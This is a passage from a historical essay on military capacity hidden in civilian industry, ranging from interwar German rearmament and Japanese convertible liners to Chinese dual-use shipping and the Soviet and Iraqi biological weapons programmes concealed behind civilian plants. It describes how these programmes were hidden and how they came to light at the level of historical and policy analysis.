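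Krupp took a large stake in the Swedish arms maker Bofors and sent engineers there to keep working on guns. Rheinmetall used a factory at Solothurn in Switzerland. In 1922 German shipyards set up a design office in The Hague under a Dutch name, Ingenieurskantoor voor Scheepsbouw, and the German navy subsidised it. The office designed submarines for foreign customers, and yards abroad built eight of them for Finland, Turkey and Spain. Unlike the tractors, these boats served their buyers' stated purpose, but they also let German engineers test new designs and keep their skills.

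It is unclear whether all this broke the treaty. Germany had promised not to make, import or export arms, and a Dutch company that sold drawings to Finland arguably did none of these things. In January 1929 a committee of Allied officers under Foch found a German firm, Rohrbach, advertising military aircraft in its catalogue, which it meant to build at its Copenhagen branch. Foch called this a violation because the firm operated under German law, but the Allies took no action.

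### The mobilisation office

The treaty forbade Germany to prepare for mobilisation, but from the mid-1920s the army did so through a small economic staff hidden in its ordnance office. The staff wanted to know which civilian factories could make weapons in a war, how many they could make, and how soon. It relied on retired officers who visited firms, and on a group of industrialists who called themselves the Statistical Society and could ask for production figures without arousing suspicion. The British knew the outline of this work, and Milne reported in 1930 that the main federation of German industry was collecting figures on how much armour plate and other war material its members could produce.

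The staff listed factories but, like the American army in its factory surveys, placed no orders with them. The army planned an emergency force of sixteen divisions, later twenty-one, but found that it could not equip even that. The government's first secret armaments programme, adopted in 1928, provided about 350 million marks over five years, mostly for modest stocks. In March 1933 the army command reported that it had enough ammunition for fourteen days of war with Poland.

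German industry as a whole was much stronger than these results suggest. Germany's chemical industry was the largest in Europe, and Milne thought it could switch quickly to making poison gas. But the army had few orders to give, and most firms had little interest in keeping idle tooling for a war that might never come. The planners had found plenty of latent capacity, but it would take a long time to convert, and they had no money to speed up the process.

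### What the Allies knew

The commission's findings reached the public in 1925. In June a Reuters dispatch, printed in the Auckland Star as *Arms in Germany* (1925), said that the commission accused the Germans of obstruction and of hiding surplus weapons. *Germany's Rifle Stores*, another newspaper account of the commission's report, said that Germany had still not corrected nearly all the violations known in 1922. That October Krupp finally began to demolish its large gun-making plants.

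By then relations were improving. In the Locarno agreements of 1925 Germany accepted its western borders, and in September 1926 it joined the League of Nations. The British were keen to end the inspections. Morgan later claimed that the Allies had given up the commission in exchange for Locarno, even though they knew of violations.

The most damaging disclosures came as the Allies were settling the date of the commission's withdrawal. On 3 December 1926 the *Manchester Guardian* published an article on the German army's secret dealings with the Soviet Union, including the agreement with Junkers to build military aircraft there. Far Outliers' *Russo-German Rearmament, 1926* (2024), which excerpts the historian Frank McDonough, identifies the author as Frederick Voigt, the paper's Berlin correspondent. Tanner says that German Social Democrats had leaked the story. Eight days after the article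 appeared, the Allies announced that the commission would leave at the end of January.

On 16 December 1926 (Weimarer Republik, *December 1926*), the Social Democrat Philipp Scheidemann repeated the charges in the German parliament and added to them. He said officers had travelled to Russia on false passports to help set up an arms industry, and he named four ships that had brought shells from Leningrad to Stettin that autumn. According to *Crisis in Reichstag*, a cable report of the debate, Chancellor Marx declined to answer and said the details concerned past events. His government fell the next day. The Spectator (1926) noted that Scheidemann seemed to have surprised the Germans, although British newspapers had been publishing such facts for months.

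The commission left on schedule. Foch announced that Germany had fully complied with its disarmament obligations. Time's *Momentous Transition* said that this was untrue and that Foch knew it better than anyone, but that the Allies were right to accept the claim because Germany had disarmed enough to make France safe.

The commission's final report was less reassuring, and the Allied governments kept it secret. After pressure from a Belgian senator, parts of it came out in November 1933, nine months after Hitler became chancellor. The extracts in *Germany's Obligations* described hidden stocks of arms, a militarised police force, and an army whose training was ultimately for war.

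The Allies kept watching Germany after the inspectors left. Foch's committee went through German newspapers and trade catalogues, and attachés watched manoeuvres and talked to officers. In a 1930 report, Milne named eight German plants that were making arms illegally. In October 1933, seventeen months before Hitler announced rearmament, General Gamelin, a senior French commander, told the British attaché in Paris that Germany was rearming faster than one might think possible.

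### Why they did not act

The French and British had disagreed about enforcement from the start. French leaders thought that Germany was acting in bad faith and wanted to occupy territory in response. British leaders blamed most delays on Germany's internal disorder and suspected that France was using disarmament as an excuse to keep Germany weak. After 1923 the commission could act only by unanimous vote, which gave the British a veto. The occupation of the Ruhr had also discredited the use of force, because it had halted inspections.

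The disclosures of 1926 gave the Allies another reason to hold back. Tanner argues that the Allies had come to fear a German alliance with the Soviet Union more than German violations of the treaty. Punishing Germany for working with Moscow might have pushed the two countries closer together.

After 1927 it was unclear who should respond to German violations. The League Council could order an investigation by majority vote but never did. Foch kept sending complaints to the Conference of Ambassadors, the Allied body in Paris that had overseen the inspectors, but from 1928 its British member refused to sign protests because he thought the matter now belonged to the League. The conference broke up in 1931.

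Each decision to let a violation pass was defensible, since most violations were small. Milne judged in 1930 that the German army was no threat to the peace of Europe. But Germany learned that the Allies could detect a violation and do nothing, and by the time the violations became large, the Allies had lost the means to respond. The threat of May 1921 had achieved more than the much better information available in 1933. Hitler seems to have feared a French response. He avoided any open break with the treaty until March 1935, after Germany had recovered the Saar, a coal region that France might otherwise have seized.

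### How much of a head start?

The figures from before and after 1933 make it hard to accept John Wheeler-Bennett's account of secret rearmament in *The Nemesis of Power* (1954). He credited General von Seeckt, who ran the army until 1926, with evading the Treaty of Versailles through "clandestine brilliance" and with "staggering success".

| | Before Hitler's build-up | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
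| Tanks | 10 in 1931 | Over 3,000 in September 1939 |
| Military aircraft | 70 in 1931 | 1,968 aircraft of all kinds built in 1934, 3,183 in 1935 and 8,295 in 1939 |
| Army | About 100,000 men in early 1933 | 240,000 ordered for October 1934; 550,000 announced as the target in March 1935 |

The government had been rearming in secret on a large scale for more than a year before the announcement of March 1935, so that date is not the best dividing line. The government hid part of the cost through the Metallurgical Research Corporation, a shell company that big industrial firms set up in 1933. Arms makers took payment in bills drawn on this company, so the debt did not appear in the published budget. The bills came to about 12 billion marks by 1938, more than thirty times the whole 1928 programme.

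Conversion took time even when money was available. Hitler decided in late 1933 to triple the army to 300,000 men, but shortages of weapons and equipment delayed the expansion for about eighteen months. The aircraft industry had only about 4,000 workers at the start of 1933. Both the shortages and the small workforce suggest that firms were not holding a large hidden capacity in reserve.

Several historians have concluded that the secret work before 1933 added little to Germany's strength. Berenice Carroll, who studied the ordnance office's mobilisation plans, found that the pace of rearmament hardly changed after the inspectors left. Richard Shuster's *German Disarmament After World War I* argues that the inspectors destroyed Germany's ability to threaten European security. Tanner points out that the illegally trained soldiers together would not have matched the French army's active forces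 and had no heavy weapons. He takes the research and testing more seriously, because they kept German designers from falling behind.

Submarines are the best evidence for such a head start. On 18 June 1935 Britain agreed that Germany could have them, and the German navy commissioned its first new boat eleven days later. The Hague office had already developed the design through a boat built in Finland, and the navy had been secretly storing parts at Kiel. Germany had finished the slow steps in advance, so almost no conversion time remained when submarines became legal. But the first German boat was a small coastal type, and Germany began the war in 1939 with only 57 submarines.

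The secret work contributed less to tanks. The Panzer I's design drew more on the British chassis than on the ten "tractors", although officers and engineers learned from the trials at Kazan what to ask for in later models. The most useful aircraft from these years was the Ju 52, which Junkers had developed as an airliner and would probably have built without any military plan. The secret work may have saved Germany two or three years of design in some fields, but building large forces from those designs still took several years of heavy spending, and the Allies could see it happening for most of that time.

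## Merchant ships built for conversion: Japan in the 1930s and China today

The Washington Naval Treaty, unlike the Treaty of Versailles, was a bargain among victors, and no inspectors enforced it. The United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy signed it in February 1922 (text in Foreign Relations of the United States, *Conference on the Limitation of Armament*, 1922). Article XIV forbade the five powers to prepare merchant ships in peacetime for "warlike armaments" that would turn them into warships, except by stiffening their decks to carry guns of up to six inches in calibre.

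The negotiators had recently seen merchant ships converted for war. Before the First World War, the British government had helped pay for the liners Lusitania and Mauretania on condition that the navy could use them as armed cruisers. Both sides armed liners in 1914, and that September the British liner Carmania sank the German liner Cap Trafalgar in a gun battle. Big liners burned too much coal and were too easy to hit, but smaller ships did better. The German raider Möwe, built to carry bananas, captured or sank about forty ships.

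An agreement to cut navies would make such ships more important, because a country's merchant fleet would matter more the fewer warships it had. Harding and Hughes (1921) made this point in *Conference on the Limitation of Armament*, in the final paragraph of the American plan set out on the conference's first day. The Americans wanted rules on the features that made merchant ships convertible, but their draft exempted vessels "readily convertible from merchant vessels" from the tonnage limits. They proposed no limits on aircraft, because navies could easily adapt commercial types.

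A newspaper cable of January 1922, preserved in New Zealand's Papers Past archive, reported that France would probably ask for a definition of a merchant ship, to stop countries converting large, fast vessels into cruisers. Britain had the most to lose from a strict rule because it had the largest merchant fleet. The exception for stiffened decks preserved much of Britain's advantage. After a later round of naval talks collapsed, Time reported that American officers had long worried about fast British liners that could become light warships simply by mounting guns.

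Article XIV was written for the kind of conversion navies knew from the First World War, in which liners were fitted with guns. An aircraft carrier needs few guns, but it does need a hangar, lifts, a flight deck and tanks for aviation fuel. A lawyer could argue that leaving space for a lift was not preparation for installing armaments. The article also applied only in peacetime. Salmond (1922), New Zealand's delegate, pointed out in his report *Conference on the Limitation of Armaments* that once war began, the treaty left each country free to fight with whatever it could build.

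### Japan's convertible ships

The Washington Naval Treaty limited Japan to 81,000 tons of aircraft carriers, while the United States and Britain were allowed 135,000 tons each. Japan used about 54,000 tons of its allowance on Akagi and Kaga, two large carriers it converted from unfinished capital ships, as the treaty permitted. Carriers of 10,000 tons or less did not count toward the limit until the London Naval Treaty of 1930 included them.

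The Japanese navy therefore ordered support ships that it could later turn into carriers. Three were submarine tenders, which supply submarines with fuel, torpedoes and spare parts and give their crews somewhere to rest. Taigei entered service in 1934, and the navy laid down Tsurugizaki and Takasaki over the next fifteen months. It also built two seaplane tenders, Chitose and Chiyoda, so that they could be converted too. Article XIV did not cover any of these ships because they were naval vessels. The London treaty exempted naval support ships from its limits if they were slow, lightly armed and not equipped for aircraft to land on. A tender could meet those conditions until the navy began to convert it. These ships gave Japan latent capacity, although it was only partly civilian.

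The liners were more clearly civilian. In late 1938 Nippon Yusen Kaisha (NYK), Japan's leading shipping line, ordered two luxury passenger ships, Kashiwara Maru and Izumo Maru. The navy ministry agreed to pay 60 per cent of the building cost, and in return the company accepted a design that the navy could convert into carriers. The specification included:

- a double hull and more fuel capacity than the route required
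- a strengthened main deck and more height between decks
- passenger accommodation arranged to leave room for aircraft lifts and hangars
- space for extra wiring and bulkheads
- tanks for aviation petrol.

Most of these features have an innocent explanation on their own. A double hull makes a liner safer, high ceilings please first-class passengers, and extra fuel gives longer range. The aviation petrol tanks and the engine power are much harder to explain. NYK wanted no more than 24 knots, to save fuel, while the navy wanted at least 25.5. They compromised by installing the more powerful turbines and limiting them to 80 per cent of full power in peacetime.

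An outsider with the complete drawings could have worked out the ship's purpose, but one watching the hull from the harbour probably could not have, even though Vaynman and Volpe rate military and civilian ships as easy to tell apart. The subsidy was weaker evidence than the drawings because many governments subsidised liners for trade and prestige, as well as for possible use as troopships.

Japan broke no treaty by building these two liners. It had given notice in December 1934 that it would leave the Washington treaty, which expired at the end of 1936, and the shipyards laid the liners' keels in 1939. The navy also subsidised several smaller liners that it later converted.

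### How long the conversions took

The table gives approximate times from the start of work, or from the navy's purchase for Kashiwara Maru and Izumo Maru. The last ship, included for comparison, was a German liner that the war had trapped in Japan. Her builders had not planned her as a Japanese carrier.

| Original ship | Carrier | In service as a carrier | Months | Fate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takasaki, tender | Zuihō | December 1940 | 12 | Sunk October 1944 |
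| Tsurugizaki, tender | Shōhō | November 1941 | 12 | Sunk May 1942 |
| Taigei, tender | Ryūhō | November 1942 | 11 | Survived, badly damaged |
| Kasuga Maru, liner | Taiyō | September 1941 | 4 | Sunk August 1944 |
| Yawata Maru, liner | Un'yō | May 1942 | 6 | Sunk September 1944 |
| Nitta Maru, liner | Chūyō | November 1942 | 6 | Sunk December 1943 |
| Kashiwara Maru, liner | Jun'yō | May 1942 | 15 | Survived, damaged |
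| Izumo Maru, liner | Hiyō | July 1942 | 17–18 | Sunk June 1944 |
| Argentina Maru, liner | Kaiyō | November 1943 | 11 | Wrecked 1945 |
| Scharnhorst, German liner | Shin'yō | November 1943 | 14 | Sunk November 1944 |

The navy had expected to convert Taigei in three months, but the work took eleven. The ship's diesel engines had never worked well, so the yard replaced them with destroyer turbines. In April 1942 an American bomber from the Doolittle raid hit the ship in dock.

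The figures for the two large liners include finishing ships that were still on the slipway. When the navy bought them in February 1941, Kashiwara Maru had been under construction for 23 months and Izumo Maru for 14, and neither was launched until June. Jun'yō took a little over three years from keel-laying to service, about as long as Hiryū, a carrier of similar length designed as a warship. The arrangement saved no building time overall, but when Japan decided it wanted more carriers, two large hulls were already well advanced.

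This approach saved less money than one might expect from the subsidy. The navy paid about 48 million yen for the two ships, then budgeted another 38 million to convert them and 28 million for weapons and aircraft.

American experience casts doubt on the value of this preparation. In March 1941 the US Navy acquired an ordinary cargo ship, Mormacmail, and less than three months later commissioned her as the escort carrier Long Island. She was small and slow, like Taiyō, and less capable than Jun'yō. But her conversion shows that a navy with free dockyard space could quickly make a simple carrier from a ship not designed for the purpose. Japan's yards were crowded, especially after 1941, and building ships with strengthened decks did not give the yards more dock space or electricians.

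### How the converted carriers fought

Converted merchant ships and naval auxiliaries were a minor part of Japan's carrier force when the war began. Japan had laid down all six carriers that attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941 as warships, including two that began as capital ships and were later converted. American aircraft sank the converted carrier Shōhō in the Battle of the Coral Sea the following May, within about six months of her entering service.

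Jun'yō and Hiyō became much more important after Japan lost four large carriers at Midway in June 1942. The navy reclassified Jun'yō from an auxiliary carrier to a regular one. At the Battle of the Santa Cruz Islands that October, her aircraft hit the American carrier Hornet, a battleship and a cruiser. One of her torpedo bombers hit Hornet again while the Americans were trying to save the ship, and they gave up the attempt. Hiyō missed the battle because her machinery had broken down.

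The two ships' civilian origins left them with some lasting weaknesses. Their merchant engines were more than four times as heavy as Hiryū's, yet the ships could reach only about 25.5 knots, compared with Hiryū's 34. The builders could add little armour. In June 1944 Hiyō sank after a single aerial torpedo hit the ship and petrol vapour exploded. Each ship carried around fifty aircraft, a respectable number but fewer than Japan's largest purpose-built carriers held.

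The smaller liners were less useful. Taiyō could reach only 21 knots, which made it hard to launch heavily loaded aircraft. The navy mostly used Taiyō and its two sister ships to ferry aircraft and later to escort convoys, and American submarines sank all three.

By 1944 Japan was short of trained carrier pilots, a problem that converting ships could not solve. Jun'yō spent late 1944 carrying cargo because it had no aircraft. The United States was also launching carriers far faster than Japan could. One American company delivered fifty small escort carriers in about a year.

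Converted ships gave Japan a useful reserve at the worst moment of 1942, but they could not make up for its much smaller shipbuilding industry. Germany's secret submarine designs were limited in much the same way.

### What the Americans knew

Japan tried to hide the conversions once they began, calling the two large liners No. 1001 Ship and No. 1002 Ship. The Americans found the converted ships but had difficulty identifying them. At the Battle of the Coral Sea they thought Shōhō was called "Ryukaku", and for much of the war they called Jun'yō "Hayataka", another reading of the characters in her name.

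Before the war, Japan's rivals had few grounds for protest. The Japanese subsidies were legal once the treaties lapsed, and the United States was doing something similar. The US Merchant Marine Act of 1936 called for a merchant fleet that could serve as a military auxiliary in wartime, and the US Navy helped pay for fast tankers, four of which it converted into escort carriers in 1942. A rival who learned of the liners' petrol tanks would have had good evidence that Japan planned to convert the ships, but not that it planned to start a war.

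### China's rules for civilian ships

China has put much of its planning into published laws. The National Defence Mobilisation Law, in force since July 2010, lets the government requisition civilian property in an emergency, with compensation, and requires certain construction projects and products to meet defence needs in advance. A transport law that took effect in 2017 covers shipping, aviation, roads and railways.

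In 2015 Chinese state media reported that the government had approved technical standards for making new civilian ships useful to the armed forces. The standards cover container ships, bulk carriers, multipurpose and general cargo ships, and roll-on/roll-off ships, which have ramps for vehicles. Their military value depends on what they require, since stronger vehicle decks would be more useful than an extra radio. Public accounts give little engineering detail, so outsiders cannot easily tell how many ships comply or how much the standards changed their design.

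The laws are part of a wider policy that China calls military-civil fusion, under which it tries to get civilian and military organisations to share technology, infrastructure and people. Xi Jinping made it a national strategy in 2015, and in 2017 he took charge of a new party commission to direct it. After the United States began citing the policy to justify restrictions on Chinese companies, Chinese officials used the term less often in public. They now tend to speak of integrating national strategic systems and capabilities, but there is little sign that they have abandoned the aim.

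The Chinese government presents mobilisation as ordinary defensive preparation. The 2010 law allows it when the country's sovereignty, unity, territorial integrity or security is under threat, and gives the decision to the national legislature's standing committee. Chinese officials correctly add that other countries, including the United States, also combine civilian and military resources. Britain, for example, requisitioned the container ship Atlantic Conveyor in 1982 during the Falklands War and adapted its decks for aircraft. The ship sailed within about two weeks of being requisitioned, and an Argentine missile attack destroyed it a month later.

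American analysts pay more attention to what China might mobilise for. Beijing regards Taiwan as part of China and has not renounced force, so a threat to national "unity" could include steps that Taiwan's government considers lawful self-government. Lonnie Henley, a former US intelligence officer, argued in 2022 that civilian shipping is central to China's invasion plans and not just a stopgap until the navy has enough landing ships. Taiwan's defence ministry sees the same preparations but judged in 2024 that China still lacked the landing equipment and logistics for a full invasion.

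A government can sincerely regard a law as defensive and also intend to use it in a war over Taiwan, so these accounts conflict less than they seem to. Outsiders can learn from the law that China has a plan to use civilian ships, which is more than Allied inspectors could learn from most German factories. The law does not show whether or when Chinese leaders would order an attack.

### Car ferries on the beach

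Ferries need less conversion than liners because a ship that carries lorries between Chinese ports can carry army lorries on the same deck. But getting the lorries ashore is difficult if the defenders have damaged or blocked the harbours.

Chinese forces have been practising landings from civilian ships. By 2020 engineers had strengthened the stern ramp of the ferry Bang Chui Dao so that amphibious vehicles could drive off it into the sea. Later exercises used floating piers and civilian deck cargo ships, which have a broad open deck and sit lower in the water. In November 2025 Reuters reported, based on satellite images and ship-tracking data, that civilian ferries and cargo ships had joined landing exercises on a beach in Guangdong that summer.

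Early in 2025 photographs also showed a new kind of barge at a shipyard in Guangzhou. These barges lower legs to the seabed and extend a long road bridge to the shore, so that ferries can unload where there is no port. They could serve in disaster relief, but it is hard to see why a commercial operator would want several of them. They are better evidence than the ferries that China intends to prepare for landings, because the ferries also carry paying passengers on scheduled services.

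Analysts disagree about how much the exercises prove. J. Michael Dahm, a retired US naval intelligence officer who studied them using satellite images, concluded in 2022 that the civilian fleet probably could not yet support a major invasion of Taiwan. Many of the landings were small, unopposed and made in calm water. The newer barges address one of the weaknesses he identified, but they are large, slow to set up and easy to find. Ferries also lack the damage control and defences of a naval landing ship.

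A ferry that already has the right ramp and a crew that has trained with the army may take only days to convert. But a large invasion would need many ferries at once, and ship-tracking services and stranded passengers would notice when they left their normal routes to gather near army bases. Regular summer exercises make this warning sign less reliable, because each year rivals see ferries and troops assemble and then go home. How much warning rivals get depends on whether they can tell invasion preparations from the annual exercises, perhaps by the number of ships or the movement of ammunition and medical supplies.

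### Yards that build for both

Several large Chinese shipyards build warships and merchant ships on the same site. Jiangnan, near Shanghai, built the aircraft carrier Fujian and also builds container ships for foreign owners, including a Taiwanese company. Hudong-Zhonghua, another Shanghai yard, builds amphibious assault ships and liquefied natural gas tankers.

China's shipyards are openly dual-use. Commercial orders help pay for docks, cranes, steel suppliers and trained welders that the navy can also use. Foreign customers therefore support China's naval capacity even when none of their money goes directly to a warship. Outsiders can count hulls in satellite images, but they cannot see from them how a yard would divide its workforce in a war, or how many of its commercial welders could work to naval standards.

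Discussions of this capacity often cite the claim that China can build more than 200 times as much shipping as the United States. The figure comes from a US naval intelligence slide that circulated online in 2023. The navy confirmed that the slide was genuine, according to The War Zone's *Alarming Navy Intel Slide Warns Of China's 200 Times Greater Shipbuilding Capacity*. It listed a capacity of about 23.25 million gross tons for China's shipyards and less than 100,000 for American yards, a ratio of about 232 to 1.

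Gross tonnage measures enclosed volume, while navies normally measure warships by displacement, or weight. Tankers and container ships have very high gross tonnage because they are mostly cargo space. One of the largest container ships measures more than 200,000 gross tons, over twice the whole American figure. A destroyer fits radar, missiles, engines and several hundred people into a far smaller hull, and takes much more work per ton to build. The ratio is also large because American yards build very few ocean-going merchant ships. If they built twice as many, the ratio would halve, but neither country's navy would be stronger.

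According to SOFX's *China's Shipbuilding Capacity 200 Times Greater Than US, Warns Navy Intel*, the slide drew on public sources to show context and trends and was not intended as a detailed study of China's commercial shipbuilding.

Warship numbers give a better idea of the present gap. *Unpacking China's Naval Buildup*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, reports that about 70 per cent of Chinese warships were launched after 2010, compared with about 25 per cent of American ones. If the two fleets had the same number of ships, China would have launched 2.8 times as many of its current warships in that period as the United States. China's navy has more ships, so the true ratio is somewhat higher, though still far below 232. American warships are larger on average, so a comparison by tonnage would narrow the gap.

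The merchant yards would matter more in a long war. CSIS also cites a US naval intelligence assessment that China has "dozens" of commercial yards larger and more productive than the biggest American ones. The Chinese yards could repair damaged ships, replace lost transports and build simple hulls. They could not build destroyers as fast as they build bulk carriers, because missiles, sonar, radar and naval engines come from other factories whose output is also limited. Special machinery had held up the American car makers in the same way. Crews would also be a constraint, as Japan found in 1944.

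### The missile ship in Shanghai

On 25 December 2025, photographs appeared online of a Chinese cargo ship with rows of missile launchers on its deck. The launchers were built into what looked like standard shipping containers, and the ship also carried radars, decoy launchers and a rapid-fire gun for shooting down missiles. Naval News' *Container Ship Turned Missile Battery Spotted in China* used satellite images to confirm that the ship existed and was in Shanghai.

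Zhong Da 79 is a coastal vessel 97 metres long. One observer estimated that it had room for 48 to 60 missiles, assuming four launch tubes to a container and three rows of four or five containers. The Maritime Executive's *China Has Turned a Small Container Feeder Into an Arsenal Ship* repeated his estimate and used the higher figure, 60. He was counting tubes from photographs, and outsiders could not see whether they held missiles, but 60 would be a large number for so small a ship.

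Accounts of her conversion differ. The Maritime Executive reports that she entered a small shipyard at Longhai, in Fujian province, in mid-April 2025, came out in mid-August, and had been moored in Shanghai since. *Chinese Q Ship*, Sutton's article named after the disguised armed merchant ships of the First World War, reports that the ship left Longhai on 4 November and reached the Hudong-Zhonghua yard four days later, and that the containers went aboard some weeks after that. By Sutton's dates, the visible fitting-out took weeks, but earlier work at Longhai may have prepared the ship for it, so the full conversion time is unknown.

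Within a few days of the first pictures of the ship, the yard had replaced the missile containers with an electromagnetic catapult for launching large drones, according to The War Zone's *Chinese Cargo Ship With Electromagnetic Catapult To Launch Advanced Combat Drones Emerges*. The Maritime Executive's *Chinese Container Ship Gets Mobile Launch Track for Drone Fighters* (2026) described the same change on 5 January. The change suggests that workers can swap the equipment quickly, though it is also what one would expect if the yard were arranging a display.

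It is still doubtful that the ship is a working weapon. The War Zone's *Chinese Cargo Ship Packed Full Of Modular Missile Launchers Emerges* questioned how real the arrangement was and said it looked set up for photographs. Sutton calls it a demonstration ship, but thinks China is more likely than most countries to turn such a demonstration into a real capability, given its possible plans for Taiwan. There is strong evidence that a Chinese yard put launcher containers and a drone catapult on a civilian cargo ship. It does not establish that the radars could guide missiles, the catapult could launch a drone at sea, or the navy has ordered more.

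The War Zone reports that the United States is also pursuing containerised launchers heavily, and that they have gone from a controversial oddity to the mainstream in about a decade. They are attractive because their owner can build and test them separately, store them ashore, and leave the ship in ordinary trade until the ship is needed. The ship would then show few signs of preparation, though the launchers and missiles would still need factories, tests and trained crews.

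Marine Insight's *China Converts Civilian Cargo Ship Into Missile Capable Arsenal Vessel* found that Zhong Da 79 was not listed in the Chinese navy or its auxiliary fleet and appeared to have kept her civilian status. China could not lawfully use her as a warship in wartime while she kept that status. Under a 1907 Hague convention, a merchant ship converted into a warship must carry the outward marks of a warship and have a commissioned officer in command and a crew under military discipline. An owner could meet these conditions quickly. However, an enemy who had seen the photographs might not wait to check her status, and would have reason to suspect other Chinese container ships, including those carrying only their declared cargo.

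## Biological weapons behind civilian plants, and two false alarms

Biological weapons work is harder to spot in a photograph than a row of missile launchers on a cargo ship, because it can look much like vaccine making. The Soviet Union and Iraq both used this resemblance to hide large weapons programmes behind civilian industry. The United States later raised two false alarms. In 1998 it destroyed a medicine factory in Sudan on evidence that nobody has since confirmed, and in 2002 it judged that Iraq was still making biological weapons when Iraq had stopped.

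### Biopreparat

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972, promising not to develop, make or keep such weapons. The next year its leaders set up Biopreparat, an organisation that officially ran civilian biotechnology and drug research. According to *Former Soviet Biological Weapons Facilities in Kazakhstan* (Bozheyeva, Kunakbayev and Yeleukenov, 1999), Biopreparat formally answered to a civilian agency for the microbiological industry, but the defence ministry paid for it and a lieutenant general ran it.

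Estimates of its size vary. *Nuclear Blindness* (Davis, 1999) gives 52 sites and at least 50,000 employees at its height, while Bozheyeva and colleagues count about 40 facilities. The higher figure includes workshops, garages and cover operations, which may explain some of the difference. Davis thought that civilian work never made up much more than 15 per cent of the activity at any site, but that was still enough to show visitors real civilian work.

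The secret plant at Stepnogorsk, in northern Kazakhstan, used a civilian one as cover. Construction began in 1982 behind Progress, a real civilian biotechnology plant that supplied the secret one with electricity, heat and some of its specialists. Outsiders knew the secret plant only by a post office box number. Its staff developed some vaccines, medicines and herbicides, but its main purpose was to make anthrax weapons in a major war. Bozheyeva and colleagues describe it as one of six plants that Biopreparat kept in reserve for mobilisation. It had about 800 employees in 1991 and never ran at full capacity.

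Unlike a working plant, a reserve plant can hold a large wartime capacity without leaving the traces of large-scale production. The convention bans agents and weapons that have no peaceful justification, but it doesn't explicitly ban spare capacity to make them. Stepnogorsk went beyond latent capacity. Its staff were developing weapons there in peacetime, and its builders had included space for filling them, a step no drug company needs.

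Moscow expanded its biological weapons programme just as it promised to give it up. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, attributes this largely to Yuri Ovchinnikov, an ambitious biochemist who advised the Soviet leadership. Soviet biology had fallen far behind the West, and Ovchinnikov saw that generals would pay for it more readily than health officials would. He supposedly said that nobody would fund ten drugs, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support." Zilinskas isn't sure the quotation is genuine, but most of the former weapons scientists he and a colleague interviewed agreed that Ovchinnikov had been the decisive figure.

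Soviet officials also distrusted the Americans. President Nixon had ended the American offensive programme in 1969, and in August 1972 the Soviet health minister toured some of its old laboratories, which the government was turning over to cancer research. He complained that the visit was superficial. The security services told Soviet weapons scientists that the American programme was continuing, and Zilinskas thinks the main Soviet military advocate of biological weapons probably told the general staff that the work had moved to private companies and universities. This was false but hard to disprove, because American companies and universities really were doing a great deal of advanced biology. The Soviet Union was about to do something similar to what it suspected of the Americans.

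### How the secret came out

Biopreparat stayed hidden for about sixteen years. An early warning came in 1979, when anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed some 70 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. Western governments were suspicious, but they had let much of their expertise on biological weapons lapse. Davis recalls a senior British official dismissing the threat as nebulous that year. By the mid-1980s American and British intelligence agencies had gathered a good deal of evidence but had not persuaded their leaders to act on it.

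In 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain. He could explain what each institute did and how they were connected, and President Bush and Prime Minister Thatcher raised his information directly with Mikhail Gorbachev. In January 1991 a joint American and British team visited four Biopreparat institutes. Negotiating the terms of the visit had taken months, which gave the Soviets time to clean up and prepare cover stories.

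The hosts invoked quarantine rules to keep the visitors out of some laboratories. At one institute a technical staff member admitted to research on smallpox, and senior officials then contradicted him. At another the hosts passed off weapons test equipment as agricultural. The visitors could see through many of these explanations because Pasechnik had told them what to expect. A second defector, Kanatjan Alibekov, confirmed the deception in 1992. He had run Stepnogorsk before becoming a deputy director of Biopreparat, and he had helped host the 1991 visits.

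President Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the Soviet Union had broken the convention. That September Russia agreed to let American and British teams visit any non-military biological site, and the teams visited four in 1993 and 1994. At three they saw signs of past weapons work, such as production halls in hardened buildings and room for weapons-filling lines. They never found conclusive proof, and Russia never let them into the defence ministry's laboratories. The visits gradually stopped, and in 1996 the Americans did not answer a letter from the Russian foreign minister. Zilinskas notes that Russian officials under Vladimir Putin have gone back to saying that the Soviet programme was purely defensive.

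The visits that the Russians had demanded in return caused trouble for owners who had nothing to hide. In December 1991 a Soviet team saw derelict production equipment and filling lines from before 1969 in Arkansas, and claimed that the United States was keeping a production capability in reserve. In 1994 Russian inspectors asked to see two sites owned by the drug company Pfizer. One was an old government plant in Indiana that had been equipped during the Second World War to produce anthrax. Pfizer was so worried about its trade secrets that it let the inspectors in only after Vice-President Al Gore intervened. American drug companies remembered the episode when their government later considered regular inspections.

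### Al Hakam

Iraq built Al Hakam, in the desert south-west of Baghdad, in the late 1980s. After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, the UN Security Council ordered it to give up its biological, chemical and nuclear weapons and created a body called UNSCOM to make sure it did. Iraqi officials told the first inspectors that Al Hakam made protein for chicken feed and a bacterial insecticide for crops, and the plant did make both. According to an article published by the Middle East Policy Council, the samples Iraq handed over were professionally made, and inspectors had no obvious reason to doubt the story.

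Some doubted it anyway. According to UN reports collected by the Federation of American Scientists, the plant had expensive features that a feed producer wouldn't need but a weapons producer would. It was also remote and well guarded, with its buildings spread far apart. But UNSCOM's staff disagreed about how much this proved. According to a chronology by CBW Events, which follows biological and chemical arms control, one inspection team reported in 1994 that Al Hakam could not be used to make biological weapons, and it also cleared three vaccine plants. The report infuriated some of the team's own members and UNSCOM's biological weapons analysts.

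The breakthrough came from trade records, when suppliers abroad told UNSCOM that Iraq had bought about 39 tonnes of bacterial growth medium in 1988. Iraq said the material was for hospital laboratories, but its hospitals needed perhaps 200 kilograms a year. Iraqi officials could not account for about 17 tonnes, and said rioters had destroyed much of it after the war. Each feature of the building had a possible innocent explanation, but nobody could think of a civilian use for so much growth medium.

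UNSCOM confronted Iraq with its findings in February 1995 and reported them to the Security Council in April. On 1 July Iraq admitted that it had made biological agents at Al Hakam, but denied putting them into weapons. Five weeks later Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the former head of the weapons programmes, defected to Jordan. Iraq then handed over a large cache of documents and conceded that it had filled bombs and missile warheads. It said it had 25 missiles with biological warheads ready at the end of 1990.

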